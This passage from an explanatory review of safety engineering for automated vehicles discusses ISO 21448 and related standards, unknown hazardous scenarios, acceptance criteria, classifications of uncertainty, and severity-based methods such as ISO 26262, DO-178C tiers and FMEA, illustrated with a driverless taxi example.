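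After the change, the company repeats the known-scenario tests with a white trailer at sunrise and with simulated suns at many heights. Once failures are rare enough, the scenario moves to area 1. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes identifying a hazard as moving it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it as moving it from area 2 to area 1. Only the scenario that the engineers described has moved, so another, such as a polished milk tanker that mirrors the sky, may still be in area 3.

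The last steps are to review all the evidence and make a recommendation on release (clause 12), and then to monitor the system in operation (clause 13). The monitoring includes checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). The company may have to reconsider that estimate if a new triggering condition is discovered or if assumed conditions, such as the traffic rules, change (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*).

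### How much risk may remain

The limit on the remaining risk is called an acceptance criterion, and it need not be a number. For instance, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers are used to correcting. A numerical criterion usually comes from a comparison, such as requiring the new system to be at least as good as an existing one or to prevent more harm than it causes.

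Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of an emergency brake that sometimes brakes needlessly. The average distance *B* between rear-end collisions among human drivers is *M*/*A*, where *M* is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and *A* is the number of such collisions in that year. The system passes if the average distance between its needless brakings is at least *B*. This criterion is strict because most needless braking does not end in a collision, but it is also lenient because it assumes in effect that the system could prevent every rear-end collision that people cause.

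An annex to the standard also shows how to turn a limit on harm into a limit on behaviour, which is easier to observe:

*A*<sub>H</sub> = *R*<sub>HB</sub> × *P*<sub>E|HB</sub> × *P*<sub>C|E</sub> × *P*<sub>S|C</sub>

Here *A*<sub>H</sub> is the acceptable rate of harm and *R*<sub>HB</sub> is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that the behaviour happens where it can do harm, that people then fail to control it, and that the result is severe enough to count. Suppose the company accepts one injury from needless braking in 10 million hours. A car is close behind in one case out of 10, its driver reacts too late in one out of 20 of those cases, and one in 10 of the resulting collisions injures someone. Then only one needless braking in 2,000 leads to an injury, and the company can tolerate one needless braking every 5,000 hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence,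 it needs about 15,000 hours of driving without any needless braking, which is far more practical than waiting for injuries.

Putze and colleagues found faults in the formula. The probability of each later step should depend on all the earlier steps, not just the one before. The formula also covers only one route to the harm, though there are usually several. In their example, a car is driving behind a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. The car may follow too closely because it cannot detect the ice, or it may begin to swerve when the ice falls but have to stop swerving because another vehicle is alongside. The ice can hit the car in either case, so both routes count towards the same limit. They propose adding up the probabilities of all known routes, which gives an upper bound on the harm from those routes but leaves out any that nobody has identified.

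The third fault is assuming that the probabilities are "known from field data". A car whose route planning favours motorways will spend more time behind lorries, which changes its exposure, so figures from human drivers may not apply.

The standard warns against a related error. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that developers must consider whether a triggering condition and a dangerous situation tend to occur together. Suppose low sun shines into the taxi's camera in one minute in 100, and a white lorry crosses ahead in one minute in 100. If the two were independent, they would coincide in one minute in 10,000. But if the port opens its gates at sunrise and lorries cross in one in ten minutes of glare, they coincide in one minute in 1,000, ten times as often.

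### Random search under ISO 34502

A companion standard, ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), gives guidance on choosing test scenarios for motorways and similar roads with limited access. Its method starts from traffic and the general physics of sensors rather than the details of one car's software, so a regulator can use the same catalogue of scenarios for different makers' systems. It also recommends varying the features of known hazardous scenarios to find similar unknown ones, a search that might well lead from the white lorry to the milk tanker.

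One annex covers constrained random testing "to identify unknown critical scenarios". A program draws the details of each test at random, within limits that keep the result physically possible and relevant. For a lorry joining a motorway, it might vary the height of the sun, the colour of the trailer, the gap and both speeds, and run thousands of combinations in simulation, so nobody has to imagine the fatal combination in advance. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* includes a related method that fixes part of a scenario and samples the rest.

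Random testing in simulation can find unexpected combinations of features, but only of features that someone thought to include. If the simulation doesn't model reflections from buildings, no number of runs will produce a stripe of reflected sunlight. Real roads are still the better source for finding such missing features.

The two ISO standards also define "hazardous" differently. In ISO 21448, a hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour. In ISO 34502, it is one in which harm occurs unless someone or something other than the automated system prevents it. Hard, needless braking on an empty motorway could count as hazardous under the first definition but not the second, so a team that combines results from both has to check which definition each test used.

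### The safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023, addresses unknowns through a safety case rather than a diagram of areas. The developer must write a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard has long lists of topics that the argument must address or give a reason for omitting, and it requires an independent assessment. These lists partly remedy unknown knowns, because they pass on what other engineers have learned.

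UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators for the unknowns that remain. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The taxi company might claim that its taxis detect every crossing vehicle in time to stop. It could then count how often the radar reports a large object that the camera has missed, and allow one such case in 10,000 km. If the count is higher, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt, and the company has to correct the car or the argument. This count would probably have revealed the problem with the white lorry even if nobody had thought of lorries or sunrise.

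An indicator can only test a claim that somebody has already made. UL 4600 therefore also requires companies to feed data from incidents and other field sources back into the safety case, so that a surprise unrelated to any existing claim leads to a new claim. Putze and colleagues find that ISO 21448 has few firm requirements compared with UL 4600. Its mandatory statements appear only in the short list of objectives that opens each clause, and none of the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions or test strategy requires a company to quantify risk.

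### Legal weight and revision

Vague wording matters more once regulators refer to a standard. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors of such systems to be competent in ISO 21448. Mercedes-Benz states that its Drive Pilot system, which has German type approval, meets this regulation. As Putze and colleagues read them, Germany's own rules on autonomous vehicles go further and accept compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient proof of a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

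The standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although some of its central definitions depend on that term. It defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour, and a triggering condition as something that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Trying to work out the missing definition from these terms is therefore circular. Putze and colleagues suggest starting from harm instead. A hazard would be any potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour would be any behaviour that can lead to a hazard. This small change would give assessors and manufacturers the same starting point.

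ISO has begun work on a second edition. DIN, the German standards body, lists 14 October 2025 as the start date on its project page, *Road vehicles*. ISO's project entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, lists a working draft at the study stage on 3 July 2026. The scope statement there is still the 2022 text, so it is not possible to tell from it whether the four areas or the definitions will change.

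### The problem of measuring area 3

The main criticism of the diagram in ISO 21448 is that nobody can measure area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, because a scenario leaves it as soon as someone lists it. The diagram nevertheless shows four regions with definite sizes, and developers must try to shrink the two hazardous ones. A team can count the scenarios it has moved out of area 3 but cannot tell what share of the total they represent.

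Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that the size of an area in the diagram stands for the number of scenarios in it, not for their risk. Even a complete list would not settle that number, because it depends on how finely someone divides the scenarios. The white lorry with the sun at five degrees and the same lorry with the sun at six degrees could be one scenario or two. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that the outer edge of the diagram is also arbitrary. They consider every division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts inherently wrong because anything physically possible can happen on a road, though engineers cannot write a finite specification without such a division. For example, cyclists are not allowed on motorways, but a car may still meet one there.

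The standard requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criterion. They do not need to measure the area these scenarios occupy in the diagram. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk. This approach is sound because a team that counts every needless braking over a long period of ordinary driving obtains a rate that includes sunlight, gulls and every other cause encountered, without having to identify any of them. The diagram is therefore best read as showing the direction of work rather than the measured size of each area.

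The answer depends on whether the team can drive far enough in conditions that match later use. A test programme that ends in September will miss the one week in winter when the tower casts its stripe. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, an assessment of the draft standard by the industry association ASAM, notes that nobody can run every possible scenario. It favours extensive virtual testing but criticises the draft for not explaining how to combine simulation with test tracks and real roads. Betschinske and colleagues examined the known ways of reducing road testing and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them. None could fully replace driving on real roads. This negative conclusion deserves some weight because Continental, a car supplier that would benefit from shorter tests, funded the study.

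For higher levels of automation, the same calculation produces test distances that no company could drive. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggests that a system that drives by itself but can ask a person to take over needs about as much road testing as today's systems that a driver supervises at all times. That amount of testing is feasible, but it does not follow from the calculation.

Safety therefore depends heavily on monitoring after release. Reichenbächer and colleagues list events that a car could record, including emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers by the driver and stops in a minimal risk condition. These events are recorded only if the car or a person notices that something is wrong. A driverless taxi that mistakes a white lorry for sky and passes just behind it will record none of them. Continuously comparing radar and camera data would catch the near miss, but only if someone had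 anticipated that the two might disagree.

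## The case for sorting by kind of uncertainty

The four-way classification and ISO 21448 both start with whether anyone is aware of a danger. Another school of risk analysis starts with why knowledge is missing and how good the existing knowledge is. Two of the taxi company's known unknowns show why this could matter more. The company is aware that it doesn't know when the next pedestrian will step out from behind a parked van, or how far away its cameras can detect a pedestrian in river fog. A few foggy nights of trials would answer the second question, but no trial will answer the first, so the taxis have to pass parked vans slowly enough to stop. A register that lists both as "known unknown" does not record this difference.

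### Two planets and three kinds of uncertainty

Analysts who sort this way usually distinguish aleatory uncertainty, or randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, a recognised lack of knowledge. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, by Roman Gansch and Ahmad Adee of the car supplier Bosch, adds ontological uncertainty, the possibility that a model leaves out something relevant. Gansch and Adee explain all three with an imaginary universe that contains only two planets.

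An astronomer can model the motion of the planets in two ways. One model uses Newton's laws to calculate every future position from the planets' present positions and velocities. The other ignores forces. The astronomer looks at the sky at many random times, records how often a planet appears in each region, and treats those frequencies as probabilities. Both models are sound, but Gansch and Adee suggest the first for satellite trajectories and the second for the chance of a meteor impact.

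Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains under a given probabilistic model. Suppose the second model gives a 30% chance that a planet is in a certain region. Even if that figure is exactly right, the astronomer cannot determine from it whether the planet is there tonight, but could do so with Newton's laws. The randomness here comes from the choice of model, not from the planets, although Gansch and Adee accept that quantum processes allow only probabilistic models.

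More observation reduces epistemic uncertainty. In the second model, this uncertainty is the gap between the frequency the astronomer has observed and the true probability *p*. After *n* independent observations, the typical error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.3, that is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 observations and 0.46 after 10,000. The first model also has epistemic uncertainty if the planets are lumpy bodies instead of ideal points, because the astronomer then needs to know how the mass is distributed inside each planet to apply Newton's laws accurately.

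Ontological uncertainty becomes apparent when a third planet, missing from the astronomer's model, pulls the other two off their predicted paths. Refining the old measurements will not help, because the astronomer has to add the third planet to the model. Gansch and Adee suggest as a rule of thumb that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness, though they admit that the boundary is blurred.

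They also propose a formal measure of how surprising an observation is, the conditional entropy between a system *S* and its model *M*:

*H*(*S*|*M*) = −Σ *p*(*s*,*m*) log *p*(*s*|*m*)

This is the average uncertainty about the state of the system that remains once we know the model's prediction. Its usefulness is limited because Gansch and Adee also use it to describe epistemic uncertainty, so it does not separate the two kinds. Calculating it also requires a list of the states the system can be in, which an astronomer who has never imagined a third planet does not have.

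Other analysts use only two kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) distinguishes lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, from inherent randomness. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture, *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, lists completeness as one type of epistemic uncertainty, alongside model and parameter uncertainty. The disagreement is partly about labels, since a nuclear analyst who worries about completeness is worrying that the model omits something, such as the third planet. Gansch and Adee want a separate name for such omissions because they need a different remedy. An engineer who classes omissions and other gaps in knowledge together as "lack of knowledge" may respond to both by collecting more of the same data.

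### Prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting

Gansch and Adee adapt their four types of remedy from the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, who applied them to faults. Prevention stops uncertainty from arising, for example through a simple design whose parts do not interact in unplanned ways, or a narrower operational design domain. Removal reduces uncertainty during development through safety analysis, or during use through field observation. Tolerance keeps the car safe despite uncertainty, with overlapping sensors or components that report the uncertainty in their outputs. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains and how much more will arise, which helps managers decide whether to release the product.

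They put prevention first because it makes further measures unnecessary. On open roads, they expect prevention and removal to fall short, so a car also needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios. Yet they write that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build only what they know into the car. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish cars from pedestrians can give both labels similar scores when an image is unclear. If a kangaroo appears, the classifier may do the same, or it may report a pedestrian with high confidence, because it can report only cars and pedestrians.

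Removing uncertainty during use works better because it changes the developers' model. Once cars in the field encounter kangaroos, developers can add kangaroos to the list of objects. Gansch and Adee describe development as a control loop in which the company studies the world, puts a car into it and corrects the car based on what happens. They cite a theorem from cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Developers whose model contains no kangaroos cannot deliberately design for them until field reports arrive.

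The argument against tolerance seems too strong, because it applies only to measures that depend on identifying the object. A brake that reacts to anything solid relies on a much more general model, in which solid things in the path are dangerous. That model can also be incomplete, since it doesn't cover holes in the road.

### A perception network worked through

Safety engineers often use fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its causes through logical ANDs and ORs. These trees are awkward for modeling a camera that works as designed but is still sometimes wrong. Gansch and Adee use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and a table gives the probability of each effect for each cause. They combine it with evidence theory, which lets an analyst assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them.

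In their example, a camera looks at an object and reports "car", "pedestrian" or "none". The numbers are illustrative.

| Actual object | Share of objects | Reported as "car" | Reported as "pedestrian" | Either label, undetermined | Reported as "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

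The shares represent aleatory uncertainty about which object comes next. The undetermined column represents epistemic uncertainty. In those cases the camera reports either "car" or "pedestrian", but the engineers have not yet worked out which. The last row represents ontological uncertainty, because the camera's model contains only cars and pedestrians.

Suppose there is an object in front of the camera and it reports "none". The overall probability of that report is:

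*P*("none") = 0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.1105

The unknown objects contribute 0.07 of this total, so by Bayes' rule:

*P*(unknown | "none") = 0.07 / 0.1105 ≈ 63%

When the camera fails to report an object, there is about a 24% chance that the object is a car and a 12% chance that it is a pedestrian. Unknown objects make up only a tenth of all objects but nearly two thirds of those the camera fails to report.

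The network also shows why the two kinds of missing knowledge need different work. If further tests establish that the camera labels all the undetermined cars and pedestrians correctly, the engineers know more about their camera, but the "none" column does not change, so the probability that an unreported object is unknown stays at 63%. If they instead study the streets, find that six objects in every hundred are cyclists, and train the camera to detect cyclists as well as it detects cars, the unknown share falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the probability falls to 0.028/0.0712, or about 39%.

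The published table has a mistake in its most important row, where the probabilities for an unknown object add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The row also gives zero probability to a definite report of "car", which implies that a reported car is never an unknown object. This is optimistic, because a classifier with few labels can easily assign one of them to a strange object. If the missing 0.1 belongs in the "car" column, the probability that a reported car is actually an unknown object is 0.01/0.5515, or about 1.8%. A false report of a car would then be more than six times as likely to come from an unknown object as from a pedestrian.

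The undetermined column makes this result less certain. The 0.2 in the last row covers unknown objects that the camera reports as either cars or pedestrians, in unknown proportions. Even without the missing 0.1, the probability that a reported car is something unknown could be anywhere from zero to about 3.6%. This range reflects epistemic uncertainty, and testing the camera on strange objects would narrow it.

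The 63% also applies only when an object is present, because the network has no row for an empty road. If nine out of ten views were empty and the camera always reported "none" for those, only about 0.8% of all "none" reports would come from views with an unknown object. A car that stopped at every "none" report would stop for at least nine out of ten views.

Gansch and Adee acknowledge that larger networks become cumbersome because their probability tables grow exponentially with the number of causes. An effect with three causes, each with four possible states, needs a table of 64 rows, and one with six such causes needs 4,096. Someone has to supply the probabilities in every row, including those for objects nobody has identified.

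### Who decides what counts as random

As the example of the planets showed, a question can be random in one model and settled in another. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) base their definitions on this in *Aleatory or epistemic?*. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. In lecture slides, Chabridon (2020) summarizes their position as saying that the distinction depends more on the analyst's choice than on nature. Chabridon adds that it is still useful for showing decision makers which uncertainties could be reduced in the near term.

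*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats a pedestrian's unpredictable appearance in the lane as aleatory, along with the failure of a braking system. That is reasonable for a car with ordinary cameras, which can't see a pedestrian behind a van. But an engineer who could use a roadside camera that sees behind the van would call the same uncertainty epistemic, because they could find out about the pedestrian in time.

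The two kinds also often coexist and interact within a single estimate, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) note in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. Engineers treat the wind on a building as random, for example, but they estimate its statistics from past records. Li and colleagues explain that the model of the randomness is therefore epistemic and improves with more data.

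Labeling an uncertainty as chance variation or as lack of knowledge can change what a study tells decision makers. When it doesn't, some nuclear analysts consider an ambiguous label unimportant, according to PNNL, a US government laboratory. Suppose the taxi company's engineers put the chance that a taxi will skid on a newly cobbled street at 5%. If the cause is chance variation in grip from one taxi to the next, the company can expect one of its twenty taxis to skid, and it is almost impossible that all of them will. If the 5% instead reflects the engineers' doubt about a grip setting that every taxi shares, there is a 95% chance that none will skid and a 5% chance that all twenty will. The average is one taxi either way, but in the second case the company should send a single taxi first.

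### Stirling's matrix

In *Keep it complex* (2010), the science policy researcher Andy Stirling discusses expert advice to governments. He sorts problems by whether knowledge of the likelihoods is reliable and whether knowledge of the outcomes is reliable. The examples in the table come from the taxi company.

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods well understood** | Risk: tyres puncture at a steady rate, with familiar consequences. | Ambiguity: taxis make a known number of emergency stops on tram lines, but people disagree about whether a blocked tram counts as harm. |
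| **Likelihoods not understood** | Uncertainty: a taxi may hit a pedestrian in river fog, but nobody can say how often. | Ignorance: nobody knows how years of driverless traffic will change the way people use the streets. |

Stirling argues that experts under political pressure treat all four kinds of uncertainty as risk and present one definitive answer. He describes 63 studies that estimated the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, so a minister who read only one of them would have had no reason to suspect how much the results varied. Across the studies, the results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

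Ambiguity is the most useful addition, because neither the four-way classification nor the three kinds of uncertainty has a place for it. Experts may agree on every fact about a driverless taxi and still reach different conclusions because one considers whether it is safe and another whether it is worse than a human driver. More measurement cannot settle this disagreement. Stirling recommends presenting several interpretations side by side, each with its assumptions. When he did this for genetically modified crops, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. Her reaction weakens the claim that politicians always want a single answer, but it is little evidence that the method leads to better decisions.

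For uncertainty in his sense, Stirling mentions decision rules that need no probabilities, such as minimising regret. Suppose running service on a foggy night earns the company €2,000 if the cameras work and costs it €50,000 if they don't. The company's largest possible regret is the lost €2,000 if it suspends service and €50,000 if it runs, so minimising the largest regret means suspending service. This would be true even if failure were a one-in-a-million event, so the rule is a poor choice once the company has good evidence about likelihood.

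### Strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, proposes a smaller change, in which analysts still state probabilities but also state how strong the knowledge behind each one is. He and Roger Flage set out criteria for judging that strength in 2009. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the phenomena are well understood. It is weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails, for instance if the assumptions greatly simplify or the experts disagree.

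Suppose the taxi company's register lists two events, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A door sensor has failed 2,000 times in 2 million operations, and a detector has missed a dummy in fog twice in 2,000 trials. The formula used for the planets gives a typical error of about 0.00002 for the door sensor and 0.0007 for the detector. A manager who saw only "1 in 1,000" would treat the two alike, even though the detector's true failure rate could easily be twice the stated one.

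Error ranges reflect how much data there is, but not whether it is the right data. If the company ran a million fog trials in autumn, the error range would be tiny, yet winter fog might scatter light differently. The analyst can record that weakness in a verbal rating of how strong the knowledge is. But the rating is subjective, and a company under pressure to launch has a reason to rate its own knowledge as strong.

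Aven's practice helps only with listed events, since an unlisted event has no probability to annotate. For listed events, it is probably the easiest of these schemes to adopt, because it adds one column to a register the company already keeps.

### Longer classifications for machines and robots

Researchers have recently moved towards classifications with many dimensions. Much of this work concerns cyber-physical systems, in which computers monitor and control physical processes, as in cars, robots and power grids. Khan, Beena and colleagues reviewed 186 studies in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) and concluded that the aleatory-epistemic distinction is useful but doesn't fully capture how engineers discuss uncertainty. They sorted the studies into 16 overlapping categories. The largest, with 89 studies, covers uncertainty about whether a system meets its safety goals and specifications.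 The second largest, with 53, covers uncertainty about the environment.

The categories mix causes with consequences. Bad weather is a source of uncertainty, while doubt about safety is often its result, and 28 of the 53 environmental studies also fall under safety and specification. The ranking also depends on the choice of venues, because Khan and colleagues limited the review mainly to software engineering and related venues, which publish a great deal about testing and verification. The whole team checked the final list of categories, but a single author assigned them for each research question, so the survey does not measure whether another reader would sort the studies the same way.

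*Surveying uncertainty representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) tries to unify the vocabulary for uncertainty. For the location of uncertainty alone, it found nine definitions and 26 named locations, 24 of which varied in meaning. Its unified model extends an existing industry standard so that analysts of cyber-physical systems can attach each uncertainty to a software, physical or platform component and state whether that component is autonomous. Identifying the component helps engineers choose a response, since they might filter out sensor noise but have to handle delays in a computing platform by scheduling its work differently.

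The model also keeps a scale of awareness, from level 0, complete certainty, to level 4, uncertainty about whether the other levels exist. Mäkelburg and colleagues illustrate it with an autonomous vehicle but do not test it, and their example shows how hard the scale is to apply. They describe level 2 as gaps in knowledge and level 3 as unawareness of those gaps, but they assign level 2 to a camera on the grounds that it is unaware of its own noise, which fits level 3. They also miscalculate their risk score, which multiplies a probability by a severity from 1 to 10 and scales the result to 100. A probability of 0.05 and a severity of 8 should give 4, not the 40 they report.

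Fraunhofer's research institute for cognitive systems uses a shorter list, with four dimensions: where the uncertainty is, its type, its degree and when it emerges. Type is aleatory or epistemic. Degree runs from no uncertainty, through a recognised lack of knowledge and a lack of awareness, to an inability to become aware. Because degree covers awareness, an analyst can classify an uncertainty by both type and awareness. Fraunhofer reports using the classification to work out which tests a logistics robot needed, but gives no results.

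Practitioners have tested only one of these recent schemes. Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*, describe UncerTax, a taxonomy with 12 dimensions that include type, severity, whether effects spread, and ethical implications. They built it into a tool in which a language model answers engineers' questions about uncertainties in a robot's requirements. Sixteen practitioners, four for each of four robots, used the tool for 40 minutes and then rated its features out of five.

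The 16 participants gave structured prompts an average rating of 4.25. Refining an answer by selecting an element of the taxonomy scored 3.38, the lowest of the features rated. Some participants found it hard to pick the relevant element, and the language model sometimes explained the taxonomy instead of improving its answer. The sample is too small to read much into small differences, but the difficulty of picking an element is plausible, since each uncertainty needs a label in all 12 dimensions.

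The trial measured opinions and did not test whether the engineers found more hazards or classified them consistently. It also used the same four robots from which Sartaj and colleagues derived the taxonomy. Some of the material came from an earlier study by Sartaj and Boudjadar (2025), *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, in which practitioners agreed with 63–88% of language models' answers about uncertainties. This shows that the answers seemed sensible to practitioners, but it does not show that they were complete.

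The published labels suggest that consistency would be a problem. The 2026 article classes proof-of-concept demonstrations, one of its methods for identifying uncertainty, as epistemic, while the online catalogue, Simula's *UncerTax*, classes them as aleatory. The catalogue also lists "intuition" as "other", where the article has it as epistemic. A demonstration can reveal either kind of uncertainty, so neither label is clearly right. Neither version includes an ontological type, so an engineer who suspected that the taxonomy had left something out would have nowhere to record it.

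### How the terms map onto the four categories

Gansch and Adee equate epistemic uncertainty with known unknowns and ontological uncertainty with unknown unknowns. The other schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Category | Kind of uncertainty | Stirling's term | Strength of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Aleatory at most, with well-measured probabilities | Risk | Strong |
| Known unknown | Epistemic | Uncertainty | Weak, and stated as weak |
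| Unknown known | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Unknown unknown | Ontological | Ignorance | No probability to rate |

The first row fits only loosely because randomness is not a degree of awareness. The taxi company may know from long records that 1 trip in 500 ends with a puncture, so punctures are a known known for the manager who orders spare tyres. They are still a known unknown for the passenger who wants to know whether this trip will be interrupted. Ambiguity is not in the table because people can be fully aware of an outcome and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

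The last row fits better, but not exactly. Engineers who set aside a tenth of all objects as "unknown" suspect that their list is incomplete. The camera's model does not contain those objects, so they create ontological uncertainty for the model. The engineers, however, have a known unknown, at least until an object turns up that none of them had imagined.

These schemes have no counterpart to unknown knowns because each describes how one body of knowledge relates to the world. An unknown known involves two bodies of knowledge, only one of which contains the fact. The taxi company would class the school gate as ontological uncertainty, although the bus drivers know about it. Gansch and Adee come close to this idea when they distinguish individual developers' mental models from the written models that a company shares, and note that people cannot put all their knowledge into writing. But they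 do not treat the gap between the two as a kind of uncertainty, and their remedies for ontological uncertainty are to study the domain more thoroughly and to observe the product in use.

Two of Stirling's examples have this structure. Officials were slow to recognise that chemicals they thought harmless were damaging the ozone layer, and slow to consider that brain diseases in cattle might spread by new routes. He notes that in both cases dissenters warned of the dangers before anyone formally listed them as possible risks. If the dissenters had good evidence, the officials' problem was an unknown known, and the first remedy was to examine that evidence.

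## The case for sorting by consequence, cause or control

Many safety engineers would start by asking how much harm a hazard could do, what could cause it, or which command in the system would have to go wrong, rather than what people know about it or what kind of uncertainty surrounds it. They object that sorting by knowledge describes what engineers know rather than the hazard itself. It also leaves out severity, and an inspector can hardly check what a team suspected months earlier.

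### Integrity levels in cars

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in car electronics, ties engineers' effort to the harm a malfunction could do. Engineers list malfunctions, such as steering that locks, and the driving situations in which each could happen, then grade every combination on three scales. Severity runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure runs from 1 (very rare situations) to 4 (situations that take up more than 10% of driving time). Controllability runs from 1 (at least 99% of people could avoid the harm) to 3 (fewer than 90% could).

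A table in the standard converts the three grades into an automotive safety integrity level, and adding the grades gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Steering that locks on a motorway scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it needs level D, and engineers aim for less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. A parking aid that turns the wheel too far at walking pace might score 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 and need no integrity level.

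The same fault can be graded differently depending on the situation. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives the example of an airbag that goes off for no reason. This hurts and distracts a person who is driving, but the distraction doesn't matter if the car is driving itself.

### Failure classes in aircraft

Aviation engineers classify failure conditions by their worst likely effect. Each class has a limit on how often the condition may occur and an assurance level that determines how thoroughly the engineers must develop the software and electronics involved. The last column gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software.

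| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Possible injuries and much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
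| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

Assurance levels exist because engineers cannot count software failures the way they count worn bearings. A program does the same thing every time under the same conditions, so it has no wear rate to measure. Engineers instead show how carefully they specified, reviewed and tested it.

The best argument for tiers like these is that they help a team allocate its effort and leave a record that can be audited. The team spends its time on the flight controls instead of the reading lights, and an outside auditor can check 71 objectives one by one. The weak point is the first step, where someone has to judge a failure's effect, often by assuming how people will respond. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, questioned such assumptions about Boeing 737 MAX pilots.

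### Tiers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by use, a rough proxy for consequence. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, carry duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. For systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to inform people they are dealing with a machine, and everything else carries few or no new duties. The scheme is easy to administer because a regulator can assign a tier without examining the software, but it gives an engineer very little help in predicting where a particular product will go wrong.

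The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already cover. The amendment also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

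The two new high-risk dates change little for driverless taxis. An AI safety component in a car or aircraft can count as high-risk, but the Act exempts these products from nearly all its direct duties. The European Commission must instead take those duties into account when it writes new rules under existing vehicle and aviation laws.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in five steps. Engineers split the system into components, write down what each one is for, and work out how it could fail, why, and with what effect. They then score each failure and choose countermeasures. The score, called the risk priority number, is the product of severity, probability of occurrence and detectability. With five-point scales, it runs from 1 to 125.

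FMEA's main advantage is that working through every part takes patience but little imagination. A new engineer can pick up the parts list and see what is missing. The worksheet remains useful after launch because maintenance staff can update it when a part fails in a new way.

Multiplying the ratings can rank a potentially catastrophic event far below a moderate one because it seems unlikely. In their analysis of a system that brakes for obstacles, Sulaman and colleagues gave an attacker posing as a measuring device a score of 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, while faulty sensor signals that leave the driver without a warning scored 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. Their detectability scale also appears to be reversed. It gives 5 to causes that existing checks will almost certainly catch, which makes easily caught failures look riskier. Companies normally give the high score to failures that are hard to detect.

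### Taxonomies of causes and mitigations

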